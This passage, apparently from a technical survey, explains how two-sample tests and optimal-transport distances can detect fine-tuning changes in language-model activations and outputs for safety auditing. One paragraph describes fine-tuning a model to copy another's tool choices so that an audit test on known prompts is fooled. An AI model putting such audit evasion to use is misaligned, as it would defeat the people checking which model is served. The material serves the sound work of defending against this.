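The bandwidth σ matters a great deal. If it is tiny, every k(x, y) is close to 0, and if it is huge, every one is close to 1. The usual choice is the median rule, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs of points. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, call this rule a heuristic because no theory explains when it works well. In their simulations, the median rule gave the most powerful test with Gaussian data, but much larger bandwidths did better with Laplace-distributed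 data and a Laplace kernel.

Energy distance avoids the choice of bandwidth. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) puts it in the same form as MMD, with plain distance in place of a kernel and the signs reversed:

Energy distance = 2E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

If one model's activations are {0, 1} and the other's are {2, 3}, the average distance between the models is 2 and the distance within each is 1, so the energy distance is 2 × 2 − 1 − 1 = 2. The energy distance is zero only when the distributions are identical. Reddi and colleagues explain that kernel and distance methods are two forms of the same idea, since each suitable kernel has a matching distance that gives the same statistic.

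In one experiment on language models' activations, a characteristic kernel did not consistently outperform a linear one. *MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) computes MMD between answers that a model generated at different sampling temperatures, to detect factual errors. Using the last token's activation in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the linear kernel separated true from false answers with an AUC of 0.56, and the Gaussian kernel, which is characteristic, with 0.45. For Llama-3.2-3B, the linear kernel scored 0.47 and the Gaussian 0.57. All four figures are close to the chance level of 0.5, and the method used only five answers per temperature, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either kernel.

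### From a distance to a test

An MMD² of 0.77 means little until we know what values chance alone would produce. A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that P and Q are the same. If this is true, the labels "base" and "fine-tuned" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should give similar values. A permutation test uses this fact:

1. Compute MMD² for the real samples.
2. Pool all the activations, shuffle them, deal them into two groups of the original sizes and compute MMD² again.
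3. Repeat the shuffle B times, and count the number of times T that the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one.
4. Report the p-value, (T + 1)/(B + 1).

The researcher rejects the null hypothesis if p is no larger than a level chosen in advance, usually 0.05. A level of 0.05 limits false alarms to 5% of the cases in which nothing has changed. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Stimper and colleagues, 2022) points out that the added 1s are necessary for this limit to hold.

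Power is the probability that the test detects a difference that exists, and it depends heavily on sample size. If one model's activations are 0 and 1 and the other's are 2 and 3, the four numbers can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The real split gives the largest estimate of MMD², 0.77, and the other two give −0.12 and −0.65. Because the real split is one of only three, p is still 1/3, so two activations per model can never give a significant result, however far apart the models are.

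### Swapping labels within pairs

Free shuffling is valid when X and Y are independent samples, which they are not when both models have run the same prompts. Suppose the activations for six prompts lie at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 along some direction in the base model, and fine-tuning moves each of them up by 1, so the means differ by 1.

If a researcher shuffles all twelve values across prompts, 87% of the 924 possible divisions produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.87. This happens because the prompts differ from one another far more than the models do. The correct procedure is to flip a coin for each prompt to decide whether its two activations swap labels. Only 2 of the 64 possible outcomes then give a difference as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.03.

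When a researcher keeps several tokens from each prompt, the shuffle should switch the labels of all the tokens in a prompt together. Tokens in the same prompt depend on one another, so shuffling them separately would make the evidence of a difference look stronger than it is.

Free shuffling is the right method when the two models ran on separate sets of prompts, for instance when the base model's activations come from old logs and the original prompts are lost. Variation among prompts then counts as noise, so small changes are much harder to detect. Both sets of prompts must also come from the same source, or the test may detect a difference between the prompts instead of the models.

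If both models are deterministic, one changed activation proves that they differ. The paired test shows whether a change is consistent enough to expect on new prompts from the same source. A harmless fine-tune can easily produce such a consistent change, so a small p-value does not mean the change is large or dangerous.

### Thousands of dimensions

Gretton and colleagues proved that the error in estimating MMD² shrinks with sample size at the same rate in any number of dimensions. Reddi and colleagues argue that many people misread this as showing that the test itself works well in high dimensions. As the number of dimensions grows, the true MMD² may shrink towards zero while the estimate gets no more accurate, which makes it hard to tell the true value from zero.

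A simulation's result also depends on how the difference between the distributions grows with the number of dimensions. In one experiment, Gretton and colleagues shifted every coordinate by the same amount, so each added dimension brought more evidence, and power fell only slowly. Reddi and colleagues propose holding constant the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions, which governs how hard they are to tell apart in principle. Shifting a single coordinate by a fixed amount does this. With the divergence held constant, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried.

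Their formula shows why. If the two distributions are Gaussian, each of the d coordinates has standard deviation s, the means lie a distance Δ apart and the bandwidth follows the median rule, then

MMD² ≈ Δ² / (e s² (d + 2))

where e is about 2.718. For a shift of one standard deviation, MMD² falls from about 0.03 with 10 coordinates to 0.00009 with 4,096. A bandwidth that is too small makes the decline exponential.

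The number of prompts a test needs is easiest to calculate for the linear kernel. Suppose that activations have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, that fine-tuning shifts the activations for every prompt by 0.5 along one direction, and that the two models run separate prompts. The shift adds 0.25 to the squared distance between the means. With n prompts per model, that squared distance varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2√(2 × 4,096)/n, or 181/n. For the test to detect the shift half the time at the 0.05 level, 0.25 must equal 1.645 × 181/n, which requires about 1,200 prompts per model. A test only along the direction of the shift would need about 22.

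The earlier shift of 3 units along the refusal direction is much easier to detect. It adds 9 to the squared distance, so about 33 prompts per model would be enough even if the direction were unknown. CKA ignores a change that shifts all inputs in the same way, so a test on the means is better for detecting one.

Real activations make the problem harder, because noise depends on the squares of the variances. If just one coordinate had a standard deviation of 50, detecting the 0.5 shift with the linear kernel would take tens of thousands of prompts. One remedy is to measure the shift in each direction relative to the spread in that direction. Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues did this with a neural network's hidden activations in *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning* (2020), although they used one network to compare two datasets. Their statistic is proportional to DᵀΣ⁻¹D, where D is the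 difference between the mean activations and Σ is the covariance matrix.

Estimating Σ⁻¹ is unreliable when coordinates outnumber inputs, so Kirchler and colleagues first keep only the largest principal components. The number they keep is the square root of the average sample size, which is about 21 for 450 prompts per model. The method gives equal weight to a small shift in any of those 21 directions, but it discards the low-variance directions, where a safety-relevant change could lie.

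A test with a characteristic kernel can in theory detect any difference between two distributions, but with thousands of coordinates and a realistic sample size, it may detect only the simplest differences. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) examines the related problem of testing whether two long vectors are independent. It shows that a standard distance-based test has only trivial power when the vectors depend on each other non-linearly but their individual components are uncorrelated.

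### The witness function

A p-value does not show which inputs caused the difference. The witness function does, and it uses the same kernel values as MMD:

f(t) = average of k(xᵢ, t) − average of k(yⱼ, t)

The witness function is positive where base activations are denser and negative where fine-tuned ones are. For the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3}, it is 0.73 at 0, 0.43 at 1, −0.43 at 2 and −0.73 at 3. Its average over the base sample minus its average over the fine-tuned sample is 1.16, which equals MMD² when the estimate includes self-comparisons. MMD is the largest such difference among functions of norm 1 in the kernel's feature space, and the witness function gives that difference when scaled to norm 1.

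Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution that have the same mean and variance, so comparing their means would not tell them apart. The witness function is negative in the centre and the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

With paired activations, f(xᵢ) − f(yᵢ) is the contribution of prompt i, and the average contribution is MMD². A researcher can sort the prompts by contribution and read those at the top. If most of them are requests for dangerous information, the researcher learns far more from that than from MMD² alone. For a linear kernel, the contribution is the dot product of the prompt's displacement with the average displacement, so prompts whose activations moved far in the average direction rank highest. Displacements in opposing directions cancel in the average, so those prompts don't stand out.

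Dorigo (2026), in *Localizing Global Discrepancies*, develops this use of the witness for particle physics, where a few unusual collisions may be mixed in with many ordinary ones. The paper distinguishes observations that are merely atypical from those that contribute to the difference between samples. When comparing activations, a strange one that both models produce contributes little, but an ordinary-looking one can contribute a lot if the fine-tuned model produces too many like it.

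The witness also shrinks more slowly than MMD² as fewer inputs change. If a fraction ε of the fine-tuned activations come from some new distribution and the rest are unchanged, the difference between the mean embeddings is proportional to ε, and so is the witness, while MMD² is proportional to ε². An auditor who ranks inputs by their witness values therefore loses less of the signal than one who looks only at MMD², but still needs enough samples to estimate the witness accurately.

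### Classifiers and learned kernels

A researcher who doesn't know which direction matters can learn it from part of the data. In a classifier two-sample test, the researcher trains a classifier on half of the activations to tell the base model from the fine-tuned one, then measures its accuracy on the other half. Accuracy reliably above 50% shows that the distributions differ.

The classifier here serves as the witness function. Kübler and colleagues show that its accuracy is ½ + ½τ, where τ is the classifier's average output on one sample minus its average output on the other. They also prove that training to minimise squared error gives the witness with the greatest power. With samples of equal size and unlimited data, the best witness is the probability that activation x came from the base model, p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the densities of the base and fine-tuned models' activations.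 As with the kernel version, the inputs with the most extreme outputs show where the samples differ.

Turning this probability into a yes-or-no answer discards information. On a benchmark of simulated changes to two image datasets, the version that kept the probability detected 61% of changes with 500 test images, and the yes-or-no version detected 51%. With 10,000 images, the study's main test detected 87%, compared with 79% for MMDAgg, which combines MMD tests with several bandwidths, and 65% for a learned kernel. With ten images, MMDAgg was slightly ahead.

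The choice of input features had larger effects. When the researchers added faint noise to the pixels, a test on the raw images detected it 80% of the time with 10,000 images. A test on the outputs of a pretrained image classifier detected it 3% of the time, because those outputs hardly change with faint noise. When the researchers removed images of one class, the test on pretrained outputs did better, detecting the change 77% of the time with 100 images, compared with 50% for the test on raw images. Restricting an audit to the refusal direction likewise makes changes along that direction easier to detect but hides all others.

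Splitting the data leaves fewer activations for the test itself, because those used for training cannot be reused. Earlier kernel tests used the training half only to choose a kernel. The method in *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) gets more from that half by learning the witness itself, and its power matched or exceeded that of MMD and other modern tests. When activations are paired, both members of a pair should go into the same half. Otherwise a classifier that has memorised a prompt's base activation will tend to label the fine-tuned counterpart "base" too, and accuracy can fall below 50%.

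Learned kernels are another option. The version that Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, start from has the form

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

Here φ is a small neural network, κ and q are Gaussian kernels, and ε is between 0 and 1 so that the kernel always depends on the original vectors. Training adjusts the kernel to maximise the ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation. This ratio is nearly proportional to the test's power.

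Zhang and colleagues found that this training becomes unstable when one sample mixes several populations, such as texts from different language models. MMD² rises during training, but so does its variance. They fixed this by dropping the term that rewards similarity within the mixed sample. An input set that combines code, small talk and harmful requests might cause similar instability. A class-conditional distance would avoid it by testing each kind of prompt separately.

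All these learned tests can detect changes that barely affect CKA and NBS. If fine-tuning moves every activation by a tiny amount along a direction that otherwise hardly varies, a classifier can separate the models almost perfectly while the similarity scores stay close to 1. Accuracy therefore measures how distinguishable the models are, but is a poor guide to how far the activations have moved.

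### Testing outputs instead of activations

The clearest measurements of how well MMD detects fine-tuning in a large language model come from tests on text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examines whether companies that sell access to an open model serve the model they advertise. Customers see only the answers, so the test compares answers sampled from the service with answers from the published weights.

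The main experiments used 25 prompts at a time, each asking the model to continue a 100-character passage from Wikipedia in one of five languages. The kernel, called the Hamming kernel, is zero for answers to different prompts. For two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token, up to 50 tokens. It is named after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ.

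With about ten answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking. Quantization stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking biases word choice so that the provider can later recognise its own text. Power varied widely between models. The test detected 8-bit quantization every time for Llama-3.1 70B but only 8% of the time for Llama-3.1 8B, barely above the false-alarm rate.

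The Hamming kernel is not characteristic. It compares how often each token appears at each position and ignores which tokens occur together. Suppose one model answers "yes, gladly" half the time and "no, sorry" the other half, while another splits evenly between "yes, sorry" and "no, gladly". The Hamming MMD between them is zero. Still, this kernel needed fewer samples than two kernels that can in principle detect any difference, except when detecting 16-bit precision. One of those two counts only exact matches between whole answers, and long answers almost never match exactly. With a small sample, a kernel that uses features the expected changes will affect can be better than one that can in principle detect any difference.

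Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples with a low learning rate. After one pass through the data, or 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. It did so even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. This is good evidence that a narrow fine-tune has detectable effects when the model is given unrelated inputs. But a positive result is weak evidence of harm, since ordinary training on code was enough to produce one.

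Of 31 commercial services tested for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the published weights. Some differed as much as if the provider had substituted another company's model. Across pairs of services, the size of the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on a programming test differed.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed in *AgentProv* that such tests can flag a provider that is serving the model it claims to serve. They kept the weights of five models fixed and added a hidden system message, ranging from a single space to a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Gao and colleagues' test flagged a different model in 10 of 15 cases, and RUT, a newer test based on how highly the reference model ranks each answer, did so in 8. The distribution of text had changed in these cases, so the mistake is to conclude that the weights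 had changed too.

AgentProv instead looks at which tool a model chooses when several would do the same job, such as three different calendar apps. It uses 20 tasks with 50 samples each. The kernel is 1 if two samples come from the same task and show the same tool choice, and 0 otherwise, so MMD² is the squared distance between the two models' tables of choice frequencies. The permutation test shuffles labels only within each task, for the same reason that a test on paired activations must swap labels only within each prompt. AgentProv raised a false alarm in 1 of the 15 cases with hidden messages and distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 different models. The two text tests also distinguished all 630 pairs, so AgentProv's advantage is that it ignores changes to the prompt.

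Wang and colleagues then tried to defeat their own test. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model with LoRA to copy a larger one's tool choices on 48 tasks. The test could no longer tell the two models apart on those tasks (p = 1.00), but it still could on 12 new ones (p = 0.013). A developer who knows an auditor's prompts can train a model to pass, so the auditor should keep some prompts private.

Output tests don't require access to a model's weights, but they reveal little about its internals. They miss any rotation of the activations that later weights undo. A shift along the refusal direction that stops just short of the refusal boundary might also leave the answers almost the same, while making it much easier to push the model across that boundary by slightly rewording a request. When an output test finds a difference, it doesn't identify which layer produced it. A test on activations can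 detect both of these changes, but it needs the weights of both models and also detects internal changes that never affect an answer.

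## What does optimal transport add?

Unlike MMD with a Gaussian kernel, optimal transport measures how far activations have moved, in the same units as the activations. If one model's activations are 0 and 1 and the other's are 2 and 3, MMD² is 0.77, and moving the second pair to 100 and 101 raises it only to 1.21. The Wasserstein distance, the central quantity of optimal transport, goes from 2 to 100. When both models have run the same prompts, though, subtracting one model's activations from the other's often gives the same number with less computation.

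### Couplings

Give each of the n base activations a mass of 1/n, and do the same for the n fine-tuned ones. A coupling is a plan for moving the first set of masses onto the second. Its entry γᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from xᵢ to yⱼ, and each row and column must add up to 1/n. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W_p = (min over γ of Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ᵖ)^(1/p)

W₁ is an average distance, and W₂ is a root-mean-square distance. A plan may split a point's mass between several destinations, but when both sets have the same number of points, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one matching.

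Suppose that three prompts have activations of 0, 2 and 7 along one direction in the base model, and that fine-tuning moves them to 3, 1 and 8 respectively. There are six ways to match the old values with the new:

| 0 goes to | 2 goes to | 7 goes to | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 15 |

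The matching with the smallest total distance has a total of 3, so W₁ is 1. It pairs the values in sorted order, which is always optimal in one dimension. The second row matches each prompt with itself, and its total is larger because the values of the first two prompts have swapped order.

The order p matters when few inputs change. If one activation in 1,000 moves by 50 units and the rest stay still, W₁ is at most 0.05, while W₂ can reach 1.6.

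### The Gaussian form and Procrustes distance

If both clouds are Gaussian, with means m and m′ and covariance matrices Σ and Σ′, the minimum has a closed form:

W₂² = ‖m − m′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(Σ^½ Σ′ Σ^½)^½)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures the shift of the mean, and the second term, called the squared Bures distance, measures the change in spread. When both covariance matrices are diagonal, the second term is the sum of the squared differences between standard deviations. For clouds that aren't Gaussian, the formula gives a lower bound on W₂², because it leaves out any change in shape beyond the covariance.

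The same expression appears in the Procrustes distance. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) proves that the Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance, which gives NBS its name, between the two centred Gram matrices. So Procrustes distance is also a W₂ between Gaussians, but these Gaussians have one axis per prompt instead of one per coordinate of the residual stream. Each Gaussian describes weighted sums of a model's centred activation coordinates on the n prompts, where the weights are random Gaussian values shared across prompts. Its covariance is the model's Gram matrix, and Procrustes distance is the W₂ between the two models' distributions.

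The two uses of the formula respond to different changes. In the four-point example, the quarter turn changes the standard deviations from 2 and 1 to 1 and 2. W₂ between the clouds is therefore √2, about 1.4, while the Procrustes distance is 0. Exchanging A and D leaves the cloud unchanged, so W₂ is 0, while the Procrustes distance is 2.8.

### When both models run the same prompts

Keeping every prompt with itself is one admissible coupling, so the cheapest coupling can't cost more. The distance between the two averages gives a lower limit, because no plan can shift the average of the mass further than the mass itself travels. If δᵢ is the paired displacement of prompt i, then

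‖average of δᵢ‖ ≤ W₁ ≤ W₂ ≤ √(average of ‖δᵢ‖²)

When fine-tuning moves every prompt by the same vector, all four quantities are equal, however long the vector is. Otherwise the gaps between them are informative:

| Change in the four-point example | Distance between averages | W₂ | Root-mean-square displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quarter turn | 0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Exchange | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
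| Mirror | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Some studies of fine-tuning use the weakest of the three measures. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how far fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models drift from their base models by the distance between their average activations on each benchmark. This measure would show little drift if training moved different prompts' activations in opposing directions, because the shifts would cancel in the average.

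For small changes, W₂ adds nothing to the displacements. Let g be the smallest distance between any two base activations, and suppose that every displacement is shorter than g/2. For two different prompts i and j, the triangle inequality gives

‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ ≥ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − ‖xⱼ − yⱼ‖ > g − g/2 = g/2

When each base activation lies within g/2 of its own fine-tuned counterpart and further than g/2 from every other one, no coupling has a lower mean squared distance than the paired matching, so W₂ equals the root-mean-square displacement. In the three-prompt example, g/2 is 1 but the first prompt moved by 3, which allowed transport to find a matching with a lower mean squared distance.

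We can use Tsatsos's cosines to estimate when real fine-tuning meets this condition, assuming that all activations have the same length. If each prompt's activations in the base and fine-tuned models have a cosine of 0.9998, as after training only with reinforcement learning, the paired matching is optimal as long as no two prompts' activations in the base model have a cosine above 0.9992. At 0.79, the lowest value after the heavier training, this limit falls to 0.16, and many pairs of prompts probably exceed it. Near-duplicate prompts also break the condition, but swapping their partners hardly changes the transport cost.

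If W₂ is well below the root-mean-square displacement, activations have moved into places that other activations used to occupy. This can be worth knowing, but you need the displacements as well as W₂ to detect it.

### Comparisons without pairs

Optimal transport is most useful when the two models' activations can't be paired and subtracted. The original prompts may be lost, or the models may have written different answers, so token 50 in one answer has no counterpart in the other. Transport also suits class-conditional distances, like the one used to detect the mirror. An auditor could compute these even if the fine-tuned model were given a new set of harmful requests.

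The drawback of optimal transport is its large sampling error. Suppose again that activations have 4,096 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1. Two separate samples of 450 activations from the same model would still be about 88 units apart after optimal matching, because every point is far from every other. A shift of 3 units along the refusal direction would raise that distance by only about 0.05, so the raw distance between separate samples is almost useless for measuring the size of the change. A permutation test still limits false alarms, because the shuffled samples are just as far apart. If both models were given the same prompts, W₂ would be exactly 3.

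In d > 4 dimensions, the sample size needed to estimate W₂² grows as (1/error)^(d/2), according to *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2020). Halving the error then takes 32 times as many inputs in 10 dimensions and about 34 million times as many in 50. For MMD with a bounded kernel, halving the error takes four times as many inputs in any dimension, as the rate in *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning* (2021) implies. *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* (2020) notes that the rate for optimal transport depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, so activations with 4,096 coordinates are much easier to compare if they stay near a surface of a few dimensions. The rate can also change as the sample grows, according to *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence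 of empirical measures* (2017), so a trend over small samples doesn't reliably predict the error on larger ones.

### Sinkhorn and sliced distances

Exact solvers take time roughly proportional to n³, where n is the number of inputs, so ten times as many inputs take about a thousand times as long. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) uses exact solvers for samples of up to 1,000. Larger samples, or many repeated comparisons, usually need an approximation.

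The Sinkhorn algorithm adds a penalty of strength ε that favours transport plans which spread each point's mass over many destinations. Graphics processors can solve the penalised problem quickly. For n points, the result lies between W₁ and W₁ + ε log n. The excess varies between comparisons, so it can reverse the order of two close distances, and even a cloud compared with itself scores above zero. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting half of each cloud's score against itself. As ε grows, the best plan approaches one that sends an equal share of every base activation to every fine-tuned one, and the uncorrected score approaches the average distance between a base activation and a fine-tuned one. The Sinkhorn divergence therefore moves from W₁ towards half the energy distance, which is a form of MMD.

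Sliced Wasserstein distance instead relies on the one-dimensional case, which is easy to compute. It projects both clouds onto a random direction, sorts the values and matches them in order, then averages the squared distance over many directions and takes the square root. This averaging shrinks a shift confined to one direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a shift of 3 gives a sliced distance of 3/√4,096, or about 0.05, because a typical random direction is almost perpendicular to the shift. If the direction of interest is known, it is better to project onto that direction alone.

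If the relevant projection is unknown, a researcher can search for the one on which the clouds differ most. *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (2019) shows that this search greatly reduces sampling error when two distributions differ only within a low-dimensional subspace. Fine-tuning that changes one behaviour is close to this case. But the paper also gives evidence that no fast algorithm can achieve the improvement in general, so practical searches don't guarantee it.

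Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, apply slicing to language models' activations, but to compare texts instead of models. They pass each text through one fixed model and keep the activations of all its tokens as a cloud. A collection of texts becomes a collection of clouds, and they compare such collections by slicing twice. Their measure detected random token replacements near the beginning of texts, which MAUVE, an earlier score, missed when it used only the last token's activation. Averaging over tokens avoids that failure, but Kornhardt and colleagues point out that it makes two clouds with the same average and different spread indistinguishable. Any study of fine-tuning that averages each prompt's tokens into one activation loses the same information.

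### Matching neurons instead of inputs

So far transport has matched rows of X with rows of Y, but it can also match columns. A column lists one neuron's values on all the prompts, so it records what that neuron responds to. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) treats each column as a point and computes W₂ between the two sets of columns. The sample size is now the number of neurons, and the dimension is the number of prompts.

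If the networks have the same number of neurons, the best plan pairs them one to one. Otherwise, it divides some neurons' weight among several neurons in the other network. Renumbering the neurons doesn't change the distance, but most rotations do. In the mirror example, CKA, the Procrustes distance and W₂ between inputs all show no change, but the soft matching distance is about 4.5 because no neuron in the fine-tuned model responds to the prompts as the first neuron did before fine-tuning.

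This sensitivity is useful only if individual neurons have stable roles. Khosla and Williams found some evidence that they do in image networks. Two separately trained networks matched best along their original axes, and rotating one further made the match steadily worse. The result held across random seeds, architectures and training datasets. De Varda and colleagues measured only a slight preference for the original axes in language models' residual streams, so the method probably suits MLP neurons better.

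Before fine-tuning, every neuron matches itself, but fine-tuning can change this. In *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport*, Li, Grandvalet and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned ResNet-101, an image classifier, on five narrower tasks while penalising weights for moving away from their starting values. They then ran 3,000 validation images through the old and new networks, computed the best matching of neurons at each layer, and recorded the share that still matched themselves. For dog breeds, which were already among the original network's classes, all neurons in every layer still matched themselves. For aircraft, cars and food, some neurons throughout the network matched different ones, and the share that did so generally rose with depth.

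Li and colleagues conclude that neurons can exchange roles during fine-tuning, but matching a neuron to a different one afterwards does not establish an exchange. If two neurons both learn something new, neither resembles what it was before, and the matching between them is close to arbitrary. The practical effect was also modest. Penalising change after optimal matching gave an average accuracy of 84.7% on the five tasks, compared with 84.0% when each neuron had to stay matched to itself. An auditor should check the matching before interpreting a large displacement in one neuron as a new function, since another neuron may have taken over the old one.

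In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla (2025) extend the matching to whole networks. They first compute the cost of matching neurons for every pair of layers, then solve a second transport problem that matches layers to layers at the lowest total cost. They score the match by rebuilding one model's activations from the other's on held-out prompts and averaging the correlation between the rebuilt and actual activations.

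| Models compared | Joint matching of layers | Same plan with layers shuffled | Best single layer for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B and 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

Joint matching did best in all six pairs of language models tested, and it matched early layers with early ones without being given their order. But shuffling the layers lowered the score only slightly, so most of the score comes from matching neurons. A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same number of layers, so the second step matches their layers one to one. A layer that didn't match its counterpart would be a sign of major reorganisation. Shah and Khosla also offer a version that ignores rotation, but it loses the sensitivity to individual neurons that distinguishes this family of measures.

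### A comparison on spans of reasoning

Whether transport does better than simpler measures on real activations is a separate question. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several distances within one training method. The study bears only indirectly on fine-tuning, because its data are correct and incorrect answers from the same model, but it also compares two sets of activations with no pairing between tokens.

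They sampled eight answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. They cut each answer into overlapping spans of 100 tokens. For each span, they computed the Sinkhorn distance between its last-layer activations and those of the most similar span in the opposite group. To judge the reasoning at that point, they had the model finish the answer 16 times and counted the correct completions.

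When both were averaged by position in the answer, the distance rose as the success rate fell, with a rank correlation of −0.96. Much of this correlation arises because both quantities change as an answer gets longer. Among spans at similar positions, the correlation was only −0.06 early in the answer and −0.23 later. Changes from one span to the next give better evidence of a relationship, since the distance tended to move in the opposite direction to the success rate, with a correlation of −0.42.

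Chen and colleagues then used the distance to weight tokens during reinforcement learning, so that spans unlike anything in the opposite group had more influence on the update. This raised average scores on mathematics benchmarks by about 1.5 points for each of three models. On one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they replaced the Wasserstein distance with three alternatives:

- MMD with a Gaussian kernel.
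- Chamfer distance, which goes from each activation to the nearest one in the other set and ignores how many share the same neighbour.
- The cosine distance between the two spans' average activations.

The Wasserstein distance gave the highest peak accuracy, but MMD and Chamfer distance were close behind, and all three beat ordinary training. The cosine distance did worse than ordinary training, levelling off at 48.4% against 48.8%.

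The near-tie is a good reason not to expect much from transport in itself. The failure of the average is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues say that the average harmed learning, but the difference of half a point is smaller than the 0.8-point variation they report between random seeds for ordinary training, so it is safer to conclude only that the average didn't help. Cosine distance between averages ignores their length as well as the spread around them, so the experiment doesn't show how well the plain distance between averages would have worked.

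### When a few coordinates dominate

All these distances add up squared differences over coordinates, so the coordinates with the largest values can dominate the total. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 500, and the other 4,095 have standard deviations of 1. Fine-tuning scales up the large coordinate by 2% and shifts every prompt's activation by 3 units along a direction that involves only the other coordinates. The scaling contributes 10² = 100 to W₂² and the shift contributes 3² = 9, so the shift accounts for 8% of the total. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model reduces the scaling's contribution to 0.0004 and leaves the shift's at 9.

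Other kinds of normalisation don't have this effect. Chen and colleagues divide their distances by the average length of an activation, which puts different groups of answers on a common scale but doesn't change each coordinate's relative contribution. Singh (2026), in *AEGIS*, measures drift at each layer with the Gaussian formula for diagonal covariances, divided by the number of coordinates. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 500 would dominate that sum too.

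Singh fine-tuned a vision-language model to control a robot and removed the part of each update that would have increased this distance. The model's accuracy on a set of visual questions stayed at 60.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 57.4%. The distance was therefore a useful guide, but there was no comparison with another distance, so we can't tell whether transport mattered. The distance is also an imperfect measure of drift, because the reference statistics come from visual questions and the later ones from robot data, which puts it above zero before any training.

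The scale for both sets of activations must come from the base model. Subtracting each model's own means and dividing by its own standard deviations would remove any shift or change of scale between them. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, used this effect to repair image classifiers. Blur and noise change the means and variances of a network's activations, and recomputing the network's normalisation on the damaged images cut a ResNet-50's error score from 76.7 to 62.2. An auditor who normalised each model separately would likewise remove evidence of what fine-tuning changed.

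Schneider and colleagues also found that a normalised Wasserstein distance between the clean and damaged statistics tracked the error rate. Within one type of damage, a linear fit to the distance predicted accuracy to within one or two percentage points. Across types, predictions were typically off by 5 to 15 points. These results come from one model on altered inputs, but they suggest that the same distance can mean quite different losses of function depending on what caused it.

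Scaling each coordinate separately cannot correct for the spread of activations along a direction that runs across many coordinates, as the refusal direction may well do, but full whitening can. It multiplies both models' activations by Σ^(−½), where Σ is the base model's covariance matrix, so that the base activations vary equally in all directions. A shift of 3 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5 then becomes a shift of 6. The distance between averages becomes the square root of DᵀΣ⁻¹D, the quantity used in Kirchler and colleagues' test.

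Like that test, whitening requires an estimate of Σ⁻¹, which is difficult to get from too few prompts. Kirchler and colleagues discard the low-variance directions, but a researcher can instead add a small constant λ to every variance before inverting. A large λ lets the big coordinates dominate again, and a small one lets a tiny movement in an unused direction outweigh everything else, so a whitened distance means little unless λ is reported with it.

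## Which planted changes does each measure miss?

With real models, nobody knows in advance how fine-tuning changed the activations, so it is hard to tell what a measure has missed. The example below is constructed instead. We invent a set of activations, plant five changes in it and calculate what each measure reports. Each activation has 100 independent coordinates that average zero:

- Coordinate 1 is Gaussian with a variance of 100, in imitation of the few very large coordinates in language models.
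- Coordinate 2 is +1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones. Half the prompts are of each kind, so its variance is 1.
- Coordinates 3 to 100 are Gaussian with a variance of 1.

The variances add up to 199 and their squares to 10,099. For every change except the swap, each coordinate of the fine-tuned model varies together only with the same coordinate of the base model. Let aᵢ be the variance of coordinate i in the base model, bᵢ its variance in the fine-tuned model and cᵢ the covariance between the two. The earlier formulas then become

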